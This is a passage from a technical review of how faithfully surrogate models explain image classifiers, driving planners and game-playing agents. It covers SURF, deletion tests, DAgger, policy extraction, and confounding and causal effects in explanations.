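Making the surrogate more complicated can raise its fidelity. Shrestha and colleagues replaced LIME's weighted sum with splines, which are lines that can bend at chosen points, and sampled more points close to the input. Across five tabular datasets, the typical error was on average 65% lower than LIME's.

Much of this gain came from better sampling, which doesn't make the explanation harder to read. An earlier method called LEMON keeps the weighted sum and changes only the sampling, and it cut LIME's error by 47%. The splines removed about a third of the remaining error, but the reader has to follow a sum of bent lines, some of which may combine several features. Shrestha and colleagues consider this about as interpretable as a weighted sum, though they did not test it on people.

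Kumar and Ahuja object to such trades when nobody accounts for what is lost. The surrogate represents the calculation a reader must do to get from the explanation to the black box's output. If the explanation is five concepts with weights, but the reported fidelity comes from a neural network that takes those concepts as input, the reader cannot do that calculation, and the score measures a network the reader never sees. Kim and colleagues' random forest raises the same issue, because even a perfect score for the forest would not measure the fidelity of the short rules extracted from it.

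Kumar and Ahuja examined methods that discover concepts inside an image classifier. Each concept is a direction in the network's activations, as in post-hoc concept bottleneck models, and has an importance for each class. Two of these methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP, came with their own fidelity measures. ICE's measure rebuilds the activations from the concept scores and feeds them to the network's original last layer. ConceptSHAP's measure rebuilds them using an additional neural network with about a million learned parameters. Neither measure uses the importances, so the importances shown to the reader could be completely wrong without affecting the score.

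### Deletion tests

A deletion test, the reverse of the insertion score, does not use a surrogate of this kind. The tester removes features or concepts, starting with the most important, and treats a steep fall in the black box's output as a sign that the explanation identified the right ones. Dembinsky and colleagues found 75 publications that had proposed versions of these tests, which remain in use. *FACE* (2025) measures how much accuracy a network loses as its most important concepts are removed, and *FaCT* (2025) tracks the drop in the score for one class.

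Deleting a concept inside the network has the same problems as masking part of an image. Setting a concept's score to zero may leave traces of the concept, disturb other concepts, or produce activations that no real image would cause. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that deletion tests are unreliable and leave them out of their comparison.

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026) cites work showing that the shape of a mask can also reveal what it covers. For example, a mask that neatly covers a giraffe leaves a giraffe-shaped patch. One proposed way to make masked images familiar to the network is to retrain it on them, but Dembinsky and colleagues point out that retraining can change the network in uncontrolled ways. The test may then be measuring a different network from the one being explained.

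Redundancy is harder to fix. Suppose a detector recognises a car from either its wheels or its windscreen. Deleting only the wheels changes nothing, so an explanation that correctly credits them gets a bad score. Deletion tests also depend only on how the explanation ranks the features. Giving the wheels 51% of the credit and the windscreen 49% earns the same score as giving them 99% and 1%.

*FaCT* notes that a deletion test compares methods fairly only when they rank the same concepts in the same layer. Otherwise, the number of concepts and the way importance is spread among them affect the result. The paper that introduced HU-MCD, a concept-discovery method, used a deletion test to argue that HU-MCD was more faithful than its predecessor, MCD. When Kumar and Ahuja compared the two without deletion, HU-MCD did better only when both methods used few concepts.

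D'Amicantonio and Bondarev tried to build a better test for six systems that detect crimes and accidents in surveillance video. They describe each video as a graph of people, actions and outcomes. A generative model recreates the input that the detectors receive, with parts of the graph removed. For comparison, they remove the same number of parts at random. Removing the outcomes and the events leading to them changed all six detectors' scores far more than random removal did, although both changed the input by about the same amount.

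The comparison with random removal is a good idea and easy to copy. But the size of the difference partly reflects how the researchers trained the program that encodes the graph. One training goal was to make the encoding change when outcomes disappeared, and without that goal the two kinds of removal had indistinguishable effects.

Deletion is much simpler with a simulator, because the engineer can render the street again without the car. This avoids masks and unnatural images, but redundant features are still a problem. To account for them, the engineer would also have to remove features in combination, as in the calculation of Shapley values.

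### The SURF measure

Kumar and Ahuja's alternative, called SURF (short for Surrogate Faithfulness), uses the simplest surrogate that the explanation allows. If $c_{ik}$ is the image's score for concept $k$ of class $i$, and $\alpha_{ik}$ is that concept's importance, the surrogate's score for the class is

$$\hat y_i=\sum_{k}\alpha_{ik}\,c_{ik}.$$

The measure multiplies each concept's score by its importance and adds the results. It has no learned parameters, so it cannot compensate for a bad explanation. In Kumar and Ahuja's first experiment, it took about 200 arithmetic operations per image, compared with 614,000 for ICE's measure and 205 million for ConceptSHAP's.

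SURF then compares the surrogate with the network in two ways. The first compares the raw class scores, $y_i$ and $\hat y_i$, and the second compares the probabilities that these scores produce, $p_i$ and $\hat p_i$. Over $N$ images and $C$ classes,

$$\text{score error}=\frac{1}{NC}\sum_{x}\sum_{i}|y_i-\hat y_i|,\qquad
\text{probability error}=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{x}\sum_{i}|p_i-\hat p_i|.$$

The probability error is the share of probability, from 0 to 1, that the surrogate assigns to different classes than the network does. If the network assigns 90% to "piano" and 10% to "organ", and the surrogate assigns 10% to "piano" and 90% to "organ", the error is 0.8.

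The two measures compensate for each other's weaknesses. Raw scores have no fixed scale, so their errors are hard to interpret, and averaging them over all classes dilutes a mistake on the class that matters. Probabilities are easy to interpret, but they can look right when most of the raw scores are wrong.

### Random explanations as a check

Nobody knows the true fidelity of an explanation, so it is hard to tell whether a measure of fidelity works. Kumar and Ahuja addressed this by making explanations they could already rank by quality. They used a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 101 object classes. For the perfect explanation, they copied the concepts and importances from the network's last layer. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and then replaced the concepts as well. A sound measure should give the perfect explanation a perfect score and each later explanation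 a worse score than the one before.

| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random concepts and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP's measure, labels matched | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| ICE's measure, labels matched | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF, labels matched | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| SURF, probability error | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

The perfect explanation scored 9.0% on ConceptSHAP's measure, and the meaningless one scored 97.6%. The million learned parameters probably explain this, because a flexible model can find useful information in random concepts, as Schmalwasser and colleagues' classifiers did with random features. When Kumar and Ahuja trained the same model with a different objective, its agreement stayed near 6% for all three explanations, so the measure also depends heavily on how the model is trained.

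The probability error would not have revealed this failure. For the random explanation, ConceptSHAP's measure had a probability error of only 0.125, which looks excellent, but its raw class scores were off by 168 on average, compared with about 3 for the other two measures. This is the experiment's strongest argument for reporting both errors.

High label agreement doesn't guarantee that an explanation is faithful. In SURF's results, a surrogate with random importances still matched 97.5% of the network's labels, probably because the correct class usually wins by such a wide margin that reweighting doesn't change the winner. But the surrogate's probability error was 0.862, a problem that checking only the labels would have missed.

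### Most concept explanations do poorly

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven existing methods, allowing each five concepts per class. They repeated the test on two other networks, VGG11 and InceptionV3. The lower the probability error, the better.

| Method | Labels matched (ResNet-50) | Probability error (ResNet-50) | Probability error (VGG11) | Probability error (InceptionV3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
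| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 0.936 | 0.847 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 0.884 | 0.754 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 0.844 | 0.652 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 0.616 | 0.595 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 0.738 | 0.327 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 | 0.567 | 0.226 |

CRAFT matched 90.6% of ResNet-50's labels, but its probability error was 0.878, barely better than the 0.883 of a random explanation on the same kind of network. Sparse autoencoders had the lowest probability error on all three networks. They describe activations using a large set of concepts shared by all classes, with only a few active at a time. They still assigned about a fifth of the probability to the wrong classes on ResNet-50 and more than half on VGG11. On VGG11 they also matched only 62.4% of the labels, while ICE matched 93.7%.

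The methods did no better on a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. On average, the sparse autoencoder's surrogate differed from the network's estimates by 3.7 years, and CDISCO's by 32.6. The network's estimates differ from people's true ages by about 5 years.

A third test used a network that predicts celebrities' attributes from their photographs. ICE's surrogate matched 76.1% of the network's answers, which Kumar and Ahuja consider well above chance. I would want to know the base rate before accepting that, because attributes such as baldness are absent from most of the photographs.

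One objection is that SURF uses some of these explanations in a way their designers never intended. CRAFT's importances measure how sensitive the output is to each concept and were not meant as weights in a sum, which may explain part of CRAFT's large error. Kumar and Ahuja would answer that a reader who sees concepts with importances has little choice but to weigh them up in roughly this way. That seems right for someone trying to predict the network's output, but a reader who only wants to know which concepts matter can still use a sensitivity score.

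Kumar and Ahuja also suggest a cause that designers could fix. Most of the methods find the concepts for a class using only images of that class. The concepts for "piano" then have to produce a sensible score for a photograph of a crab, which is unlike anything used to find them.

All seven methods need the network's activations, so an outside auditor who can only query a system cannot use them. SURF also covers only the network's last layer, where the class scores are weighted sums. This is the easiest part of the network to explain, which makes the poor results more striking, but the benchmark does not test whether the concepts explain anything about the earlier layers.

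The approach also applies to surrogates built on scene features. An engineer can score the exact rules or weights the reader will see, compare probabilities for all classes, and repeat the test with shuffled weights. If shuffling hardly changes the score, the score does not measure the explanation's fidelity.

### Matching the network but not its advantage

Even a properly measured fidelity score compares the surrogate only with the black box. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, asks whether a surrogate that closely matches a network also captures what makes the network better than a simple model. The paper defines a linearity score, the $R^2$ between a network's outputs and the best-fitting weighted sum of its inputs. A score near 1 means a linear surrogate can reproduce the network almost exactly.

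One experiment used a network that predicts people's medical insurance costs. Its linearity score was 0.92. The other scores, also measured as $R^2$, show how well each model predicted the true costs:

- The neural network scored 0.87.
- A linear model trained directly on the data scored 0.78.
- The linear surrogate trained to copy the network scored 0.67.

The surrogate was faithful to the network but predicted costs less accurately than a linear model fitted without the network. Whatever made the network better was in the 8% of variation that the surrogate did not capture.

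A short calculation shows why 0.92 is not as high as it sounds. The surrogate's typical error on the true costs can be as large as the network's error plus the surrogate's distance from the network:

$$\|y-s\|\le\|y-f\|+\|f-s\|.$$

If the network's outputs vary about as much as the true costs, the network's error is $\sqrt{1-0.87}\approx0.36$ standard deviations of the costs, and the surrogate differs from the network by $\sqrt{1-0.92}\approx0.28$. The surrogate's error against the true costs could then reach 0.64, for an $R^2$ of only 0.59. The linearity score would have to be about 0.99 to guarantee that the surrogate does at least as well as the plain linear model.

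The result is still a little surprising, because if a network predicts costs accurately, fitting a line to its outputs should give nearly the same line as fitting the data directly. Eshbaugh reports no measure of spread for this experiment, so the size of the gap may depend on the particular network or the split of the data. Craven and Shavlik found the opposite on their heart-disease data, where the tree extracted from the network was more accurate than a tree learned directly from the data.

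In another experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on house prices in the middle 80% of the income range, then tested it on the richest and poorest areas as well. The linearity score was about 0.65 for both the middle and the richest areas, but it did not show whether the surrogate or the network predicted prices better. The surrogate's typical error was higher than the network's in the middle areas (0.72 compared with 0.52) and lower in the richest areas (0.84 compared with 0.93). In the poorest areas the linearity score fell to 0.29, so a single score for all areas would have hidden how poorly the surrogate matched the network there.

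This is a fault only if the surrogate was meant to explain the task. A surrogate is supposed to copy the black box, mistakes included, as Burger emphasises. An engineer who wants to know why a detector misses nearby cars needs a surrogate that predicts the misses, and one that was better at finding cars would be useless for this. Eshbaugh's results instead count against reading a surrogate's weights to learn which factors drive insurance costs.

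Dembinsky and colleagues recommend also comparing surrogates with readable models trained directly on the data, which takes little extra work. If one of these models does the task as well as the black box, Rudin's case for readable models becomes much stronger. For a system that drives or plays a game, the comparison has to go beyond single predictions, because a surrogate can agree with most of the system's actions and still fail at the task.

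## What changes when the vision system drives or plays a game?

A vision system that drives or plays a video game from the screen is usually called an agent, and its actions change the images it receives next. Turning the wheel, for example, changes what the camera captures, whereas a detector's output has no effect on which photograph it receives next. A surrogate for an agent can be tested in two ways. One is to count how often the surrogate picks the same action as the agent in situations that the agent reached. The other is to let the surrogate drive or play in the agent's place and see how well it does.

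### How small disagreements add up

Suppose a surrogate picks the same steering action as the agent 99% of the time on recordings of the agent's drives. When the surrogate drives the car itself, it will eventually choose a different action and put the car a little closer to the kerb than the agent would have. The recordings contain few scenes from that position, so the surrogate is more likely to make another error, which moves the car further from the positions covered by the training data.

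If the chance of a disagreement at each step is $\varepsilon$, the chance of getting through $T$ steps without one is $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 100 steps, that is only 37%. In the worst case, the surrogate never recovers from its first disagreement, and the expected number of spoiled steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\bigr)\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}.$$

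For 100 steps the sum is about 37, although 99% agreement suggests that only one step should go wrong.

Many disagreements do no harm, however. Drifting slightly left instead of right hardly matters on an empty straight road, but one wrong turn at a junction can end the drive. The percentage of matching actions counts both disagreements equally.

### DAgger

The usual remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They designed it for learning from an expert, such as a human player steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart. For a surrogate, the expert is the agent itself:

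1. Run the agent, record the scene features and its actions, and fit a first surrogate to these pairs.
2. Let the surrogate act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the agent what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier pairs and fit the surrogate again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the surrogate stops improving.

The training data now include the car near the kerb and the agent's correction. If the final surrogate disagrees with the agent at a rate of $\varepsilon$ in the states the surrogate itself reaches, the expected number of disagreements over a drive of length $T$ is $\varepsilon T$, which grows only linearly with $T$.

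Querying the agent is easier than asking a human expert, but a vision system needs an image as input. Recorded drives are not enough, because someone has to render the view from wherever the surrogate has steered the car.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) used a variant called VIPER to fit decision trees. For the game Pong, it described each frame by the position and velocity of the ball and the movement of the player's paddle. After 80 rounds of ten games each, the tree scored a perfect 21. According to *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), VIPER also uses a network's estimates of each action's value to guide training. An auditor who sees only the agent's actions would not have these estimates.

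The Pong tree has 769 nodes, and *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person cannot work through trees this deep without help.

### Turning Atari frames into objects

In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) made an early attempt to build surrogates for agents that play from raw frames. They trained agents on 13 Atari games and wrote a program that finds the objects on the screen without human labels. The program treats the most common colour as background and groups touching pixels of the same colour into sprites. It gives each sprite a position, and a velocity based on how far the sprite has moved since the previous frame.

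A person can recognise these sprites as a ball or a paddle, so they qualify as scene features. The method depends on very simple graphics, though. In Breakout, the ball and paddle have the same colour, so they merge into a new sprite whenever they touch. In Boxing, a moving hand keeps producing new shapes.

Sieusahai and Guzdial fitted a decision tree to 25 recordings of each game and tested it on five other recordings. The tree matched the agent's action 91.8% of the time on average, from 58.0% in Boxing to 99.9% in Kung Fu Master.

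The test recordings were probably too similar to the training ones, because they differed only in how long the agent waited before its first move, and much of the play may have been the same. In a second version, the game had a one-in-four chance of ignoring the agent's choice and repeating the agent's previous action. This made play more varied, and average agreement on new recordings fell to 81.7%, even though the tree had also trained on games like this. In Space Invaders, agreement fell from 99.5% to 65.3%.

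They also tested whether the agent relied on the same sprites as a larger surrogate made of 100 trees. When they replaced the features of the sprites that mattered most to the surrogate with values from other moments in the game, the agent changed its action 72% of the time on average. That number is hard to judge without knowing how often altering unimportant sprites would change the agent's action.

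Sieusahai and Guzdial did not have the trees play the game, so they measured agreement only in states the agent had reached. The trees may also have been too large to read. The researchers used their software's default settings, which put no limit on depth, and their paper shows only the top three levels of the Breakout tree.

### High agreement with a low score

More recent studies do let the surrogate play. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) extends SILVER, which was limited to tasks with two possible actions, to tasks with more. The extended version computes the Shapley values of the features in each state and sorts the states into as many clusters as there are actions. It then picks one state on the border between each pair of clusters, records the action the agent would take there, and fits a simple model to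 these states and actions. The nine actions in Ms. Pac-Man give 36 border states, and the 18 in Road Runner give 153.

In Ms. Pac-Man, one logistic surrogate agreed with the agent 82.9% of the time but played badly. In Road Runner, a decision tree agreed with a different agent only 54.7% of the time but scored slightly higher than that agent. Some of the 18 actions in Road Runner may have much the same effect, so many of the disagreements would not lower the score. The agent may also have played poorly enough for a rough copy to beat it by luck.

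Neither surrogate explains the game in terms a person would use. The inputs are 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the frames, and nobody knows what they measure. One tree first tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, a threshold with no known connection to ghosts or pellets. Qian and Zhao acknowledge this limitation. In their user study, 30 people with training in the field worked out which action a tree would output, but a person can follow such thresholds correctly without understanding the agent.

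*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) fitted surrogates to all the states in the agent's recorded games instead of a few border states. The Atari features are still unnamed. A third game, Lunar Lander, has named features, such as the lander's height, speed and angle, but the agent receives these numbers directly, so no vision system is involved.

The table shows the surrogates' scores in Lunar Lander as a percentage of the agent's score. PPO, A2C and DQN are standard methods for training an agent by trial and error.

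| Agent trained with | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

The tree agreed with the DQN agent on 78.0% of states, and logistic regression agreed on 73.0%. Although the tree agreed more often, it earned less than half of the agent's score, while logistic regression earned almost twice as much. Qian and colleagues describe this agent as one of the weaker ones, and a modest difference can look large as a percentage of a low score.

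Linear regression failed because it treats the action numbers as quantities. Action 1 fires the left engine, action 2 the main engine and action 3 the right engine. If the scene features support left and right equally, the surrogate averages 1 and 3 and fires the main engine.

High agreement can also be trivial. In an extreme case of the base-rate problem, the A2C agent in Ms. Pac-Man chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so a surrogate that always outputs that action matches it perfectly.

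Qian and colleagues conclude that the score should be the main measure and agreement a secondary one. That makes sense if the surrogate will replace the agent. But a surrogate meant as an explanation should copy the agent's mistakes too, so a score of 198.4% is also a failure. The ReShap surrogates trained only on states the agent had visited, and the study did not test whether DAgger would have brought their scores closer to the agent's.

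### ORCAID

Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues did use DAgger in *ORCAID* (2026). Their agents control simulated machines by setting continuous quantities, such as the torque at a joint. As in Lunar Lander, the inputs are named quantities, such as angles and speeds, but they come from the simulator rather than from images.

ORCAID divides the possible states into regions and gives each region its own linear formula for the action. The boundaries can be slanted, so one condition may combine several features, for example "0.7 times this angle minus 0.6 times that speed is above 0.4". ORCAID needs fewer regions than an ordinary tree, but each condition is harder to picture. After each round of DAgger, the method keeps only the new states where the surrogate and the agent differed greatly, and it stops when the average reward falls.

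The next table compares ORCAID with three older methods on Hopper, a one-legged robot. The error is the average squared difference between the surrogate's actions and the agent's. Size is roughly the number of conditions and weights a reader would have to take in.

| Surrogate | Error | Share of the agent's reward | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision tree | 0.056 | 17% | 4,238 |
| ORCAID | 0.051 | 89% | 720 |
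| Cubist | 0.046 | 86% | 850 |
| RuleFit | 0.077 | 85% | 287 |

The tree and ORCAID had nearly the same error, but the tree earned less than a fifth of the agent's reward. RuleFit had the largest error and still earned 85% of it. The tree may have earned so little because an ordinary tree can output only a fixed set of values, and the jumps between them may be enough to topple the robot. The other three methods use formulas that vary smoothly within a region.

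The tree did poorly even though it, like the other three methods, was trained with DAgger. DAgger does help in some tasks. Removing it cut a small ORCAID model's share of the reward from 90% to 72% on Swimmer, a jointed swimming robot, but made no difference on a simple pendulum.

Named inputs did not guarantee a readable surrogate either. On Mountain Car, where a car has to rock its way out of a valley, two rules were enough to match the agent, but the Hopper model had a size of 720, far more than anyone could keep in mind. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had six language models rate how interpretable the rules were and left a study with people for later.

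### Using a surrogate to find dangerous scenes

A surrogate may not need high fidelity if someone checks its predictions on the original system. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) relied on this in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*. They wanted to find traffic scenes in which each of two planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, would crash, then train that planner on those scenes. Both planners turn camera images into a path for the car. Rendering one scene takes about 1.4 hours on a graphics processor, and the researchers estimate that a search with the real planner would take about 4,300 hours.

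Their surrogate replaces the images with a description of the scene: boxes around other road users with their recent movements, the lanes on the map, the car's own motion, and the navigation command. A person can name all of these inputs, but the surrogate feeds them into an exact copy of the planner's last stage, so it is neither readable nor a black-box surrogate. It also receives the true positions of the other cars, so it cannot reproduce crashes caused by failing to detect them. Seyam and colleagues found that such crashes are rare, as the planner had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of DiffusionDrive's collisions in a simulator.

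The search with the surrogate took about 30 hours per planner. It adjusted another car's steering and acceleration until that car was on a collision course with the surrogate's planned path. Seyam and colleagues discarded scenes where a collision was unavoidable and rendered 50 of the rest for each planner.

The surrogate's fidelity was measured on 5,119 samples of recorded driving. Precision is the share of the surrogate's predicted collisions that were correct, and recall is the share of the planner's collisions that the surrogate predicted.

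| Planner | Samples with a collision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 1.60% | 60.3% | 57.3% |
| DiffusionDrive | 1.33% | 67.3% | 54.4% |

For SparseDrive, these percentages mean the surrogate predicted about 47 of 82 collisions and raised 31 false alarms. Its predictions match the planner's outcomes in 98.7% of samples, but always predicting "no collision" would match in 98.4%.

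Seyam and colleagues accept the low recall because "a missed failure mode only reduces coverage". A false alarm wastes some rendering time, and running the real planner on the rendered scene exposes it. SparseDrive crashed in 32 of its 50 scenes and DiffusionDrive in 26. Training each planner on its own scenes then cut collision rates in a separate simulator, from 28.0% to 12.2% for SparseDrive and from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive. When DiffusionDrive trained on SparseDrive's scenes instead, its rate fell by only 6.7 percentage points rather than 18.3, so the surrogates captured something specific to each planner.

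The same recall would be too low for a surrogate used to declare scenes safe. When SparseDrive's surrogate predicts no collision, the planner still collides in about 0.7% of samples, compared with 1.6% overall. Relying on the surrogate would therefore reduce the risk by little more than half.

Low recall also makes it harder to explain why a planner crashes, because the missed collisions may have a different cause from the detected ones. DiffusionDrive collided in 57% of the simulator tests with an oncoming car, yet the search against its surrogate found almost no head-on attacks and mostly found cars cutting in. Seyam and colleagues attribute this to the planner's particular weakness, but the surrogate may be bad at predicting head-on crashes. Rendering a few head-on scenes that the surrogate predicts are safe, and running DiffusionDrive on them, would help show which explanation is right.

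## Can a surrogate match the system and still give the wrong reasons?

A surrogate can match the black box's output on every image in a collection and still attribute those outputs to a feature that the black box doesn't use. This happens when two features always occur together, because either one then predicts the outputs equally well.

Suppose a detector misses every car in dim light and finds every car in bright light, whether or not there is snow. An engineer tests it on 1,000 photographs from a town where snow falls only in the dark months. One surrogate predicts a miss whenever there is snow, and another whenever the light is dim.

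| Scene | Photographs | Detector | Snow surrogate | Light surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, dim light | 300 | misses | misses | misses |
| No snow, bright light | 700 | finds | finds | finds |
| Snow, bright light | 0 | finds | misses | finds |
| No snow, dim light | 0 | misses | finds | misses |

Both surrogates are right about all 1,000 photographs and make identical predictions, so they get the same label agreement, $R^2$ and skill. A linear surrogate that uses both features can't show which one the system relies on either, because its prediction, $a\cdot\text{snow}+b\cdot\text{dim}$, fits perfectly whenever $a+b=1$. A penalty on large weights, which many fitting programs add by default, splits the weight evenly and gives snow half the credit.

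More photographs from the same town would not expose the snow surrogate's error. Adding ten pictures of snow in sunshine would lower its agreement only to 99.0%, which most people would call excellent. The engineer has to check those ten pictures separately to see that the surrogate is wrong about all of them. An engineer who trusts the surrogate might restrict the car's use in snow, and the detector would still miss cars on summer evenings.

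Kim and colleagues encountered this problem at the traffic island, where a limit on the other car's map coordinate was equivalent to a limit on its distance. Distance is the more plausible reason because the detector's input is a picture, not a map. But that argument depends on knowing the detector's input, which the rule's score could not have revealed.

### Suppressor variables

A linear surrogate can also give weight to a feature that carries no information about the answer. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, and Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give a two-line example. In a street scene, it could work as follows. A network judges how light a car's paint is. The car's brightness in the photograph is $z_1=p+d$, where $p$ is the paint and $d$ is the daylight. The brightness of the road beside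 it is $z_2=d$. Subtracting one from the other recovers the paint exactly:

$$s(z)=z_1-z_2=p.$$

On its own, the road reveals nothing about the paint, because it looks the same beside a white car and a black one, and the network uses it only to cancel out the daylight. But the weights are 1 and −1, so a reader who judges importance by the size of the weights would wrongly conclude that the road reveals as much about the paint as the car does.

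Gjølbye and colleagues' remedy, PatternLocal, starts from a local surrogate such as LIME's. It then measures how each feature varies with the surrogate's output across real examples near the one being explained. Leaving out a term that stabilises the estimate, the new score is

$$a_k=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z_k,\,s(z))}{\mathrm{Var}(s(z))}.$$

In the paint example, the car's brightness scores 1 and the road's scores 0, since daylight and paint are unrelated.

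Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on artificial images with simple shapes hidden in noise, where the pixels that matter are known. It clearly beat the other explanation methods on the two harder tasks. But when the noise was smoothed and the shapes moved and rotated, plain edge detectors, which ignore the classifier, did as well or better. The researchers also tuned every method against the known answers, which nobody can do on a real task. PatternLocal also needs representative training data, which an outside auditor rarely has.

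The original weight of −1 correctly describes the network, because brightening only the road would change the network's answer. It misleads only a reader who wants to know which features are informative about paint. PatternLocal's scores can instead mislead a reader who wants to know which features the model uses. In the snowy town, snow would score 1 because it varies exactly with the output of the light surrogate, even though the detector ignores snow.

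### When a weight can be read as an effect

An engineer who asks why a system failed usually wants to know what would happen if one thing changed. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) illustrates this with a hiring study. Faculty members received applications for a laboratory job that were identical except for the name, John or Jennifer, and they favoured John. The name must therefore have caused the gap.

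A simulator can reproduce this design. If it samples each feature independently, foggy and clear scenes have the same mix of car models, colours and distances. Any difference in the average output, beyond sampling error, is then the effect of setting the weather to fog:

$$\mathbb{E}[f\mid \text{fog}]-\mathbb{E}[f\mid \text{clear}].$$

If the features are independent, the weight of a yes-or-no feature in a linear surrogate estimates the difference in the system's average output between scenes with and without that feature, so one can read the weight causally.

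The features in a real simulator may be less independent than they seem. For example, Kim and colleagues' traffic-island program accepted only scenes with the whole other car in view. Close to the camera, a bus is more likely than a small car to be cut off by the edge of the picture, so the accepted scenes would contain fewer close buses. Some of the effect of distance could then appear as an effect of the car model. The engineer can check for this by tabulating the accepted scenes before fitting the surrogate.

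The effect of changing a feature also includes the effects of everything else the renderer changes with it. Setting the clock to 7:00 lowers the sun, lengthens the shadows and alters the colour of the sky. A causal effect of the hour is therefore not yet evidence that glare is the cause.

Photographs rarely support causal conclusions because the conditions in them weren't assigned at random. Snow, for example, often comes with dim light, headlights and emptier roads. Adding light to the list of features helps if the collection has enough snowy scenes in bright light, but missing features can still distort the result.

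### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, turned the causal reading into a formal definition. For a yes-or-no feature $z_k$ and a process $r$ that turns features into images, the effect on the classifier is

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(z_k,f)=\mathbb{E}_r\bigl[f(x)\mid do(z_k=1)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_r\bigl[f(x)\mid do(z_k=0)\bigr].$$

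The symbol $do$ means setting the feature while leaving the other features unchanged. Without $do$, the expression would be an ordinary average over images that happen to have the feature, which also reflects whatever else those images share. The subscript $r$ indicates that the result depends on how the images are made. For example, pasting a car into a photograph and rendering a street with a car in it can have different effects on the same classifier. The definition also assumes that one feature can change alone, which is false for features that exclude each other.

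Goyal and colleagues compared a feature's true effect with the ordinary difference in averages. In one set of images, a classifier had to say whether a single bar was horizontal or vertical, and the feature was the colour red. In another, the classifier had to tell bathrooms from showers, and the feature was an object pasted into the picture. The researchers controlled how often the feature appeared in each class, and they could switch it on and off to measure its true effect.

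They also estimated the effect with a generative model trained on the biased images, as one would have to for ordinary photographs. The model either generated pairs of new images that differed only in the feature or redrew existing test images with the feature switched.

| Images | Share with the feature, by class | True effect | Difference in averages | New pairs | Redrawn images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
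| Bars | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Bars | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Bars | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Rooms | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Rooms | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Rooms | 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

The first row is the clearest case. The classifier ignored colour, but 60% of the red bars were horizontal and only 40% of the green ones were, so even a perfect classifier labels red bars "horizontal" more often than green ones, by about 20 percentage points. A surrogate that used only colour would attribute this gap to colour. A surrogate that also used orientation would not, because the images include all four combinations of colour and orientation.

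Estimates from new pairs were close to the true effects. Estimates from redrawn images were much less reliable, and one was 0.04 when the true effect was 0.39. This is a serious weakness because explaining a particular set of images, such as the system's mistakes, requires redrawing them. Goyal and colleagues warn that a generator can learn the bias of its training images and add cars when asked for bicycles.

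Two checks have been suggested for estimates of a feature's effect. The estimated effect of the class label itself should be large, and that of a made-up feature assigned by coin toss should be near zero. On coloured handwritten digits, the label's estimated effect was 0.152, out of a maximum of 0.2, and the made-up feature's was 0.003. Passing both checks does not prove that the other estimates are right, but failing either suggests that they are badly wrong.

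Newer image generators can change more than one feature at once. *Causal Semantic Guidance*, the editing method in *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026), uses a vision-language model to work out what else should change when someone sets a feature, then updates those consequences and preserves everything else. Setting "snow" might also whiten the roofs and wet the road, whereas Goyal and colleagues' definition keeps other listed features fixed. Both approaches measure causal effects, but the results can differ a lot, so anyone reporting an effect should state what stayed the same.

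### The cost of explaining in two steps

An anchor computed on a random forest, like Kim and colleagues', is a fact about the forest. It holds for the black box only as far as the two agree on the scenes the anchor covers, and good overall agreement guarantees surprisingly little about those scenes. Suppose the forest and the black box disagree on a share $\varepsilon$ of all scenes, and the rule covers a share $c$. In the worst case, every disagreement falls inside the rule, so

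$$\text{precision on the black box}\;\ge\;\text{precision on the forest}-\frac{\varepsilon}{c}.$$

With 5% disagreement and a rule that covers 7% of scenes, the last term is 71 percentage points. A rule with 95% precision on the forest is then guaranteed only 24% precision on the black box. Its actual precision on the black box will usually be much higher, but this cannot be confirmed from the forest's score.

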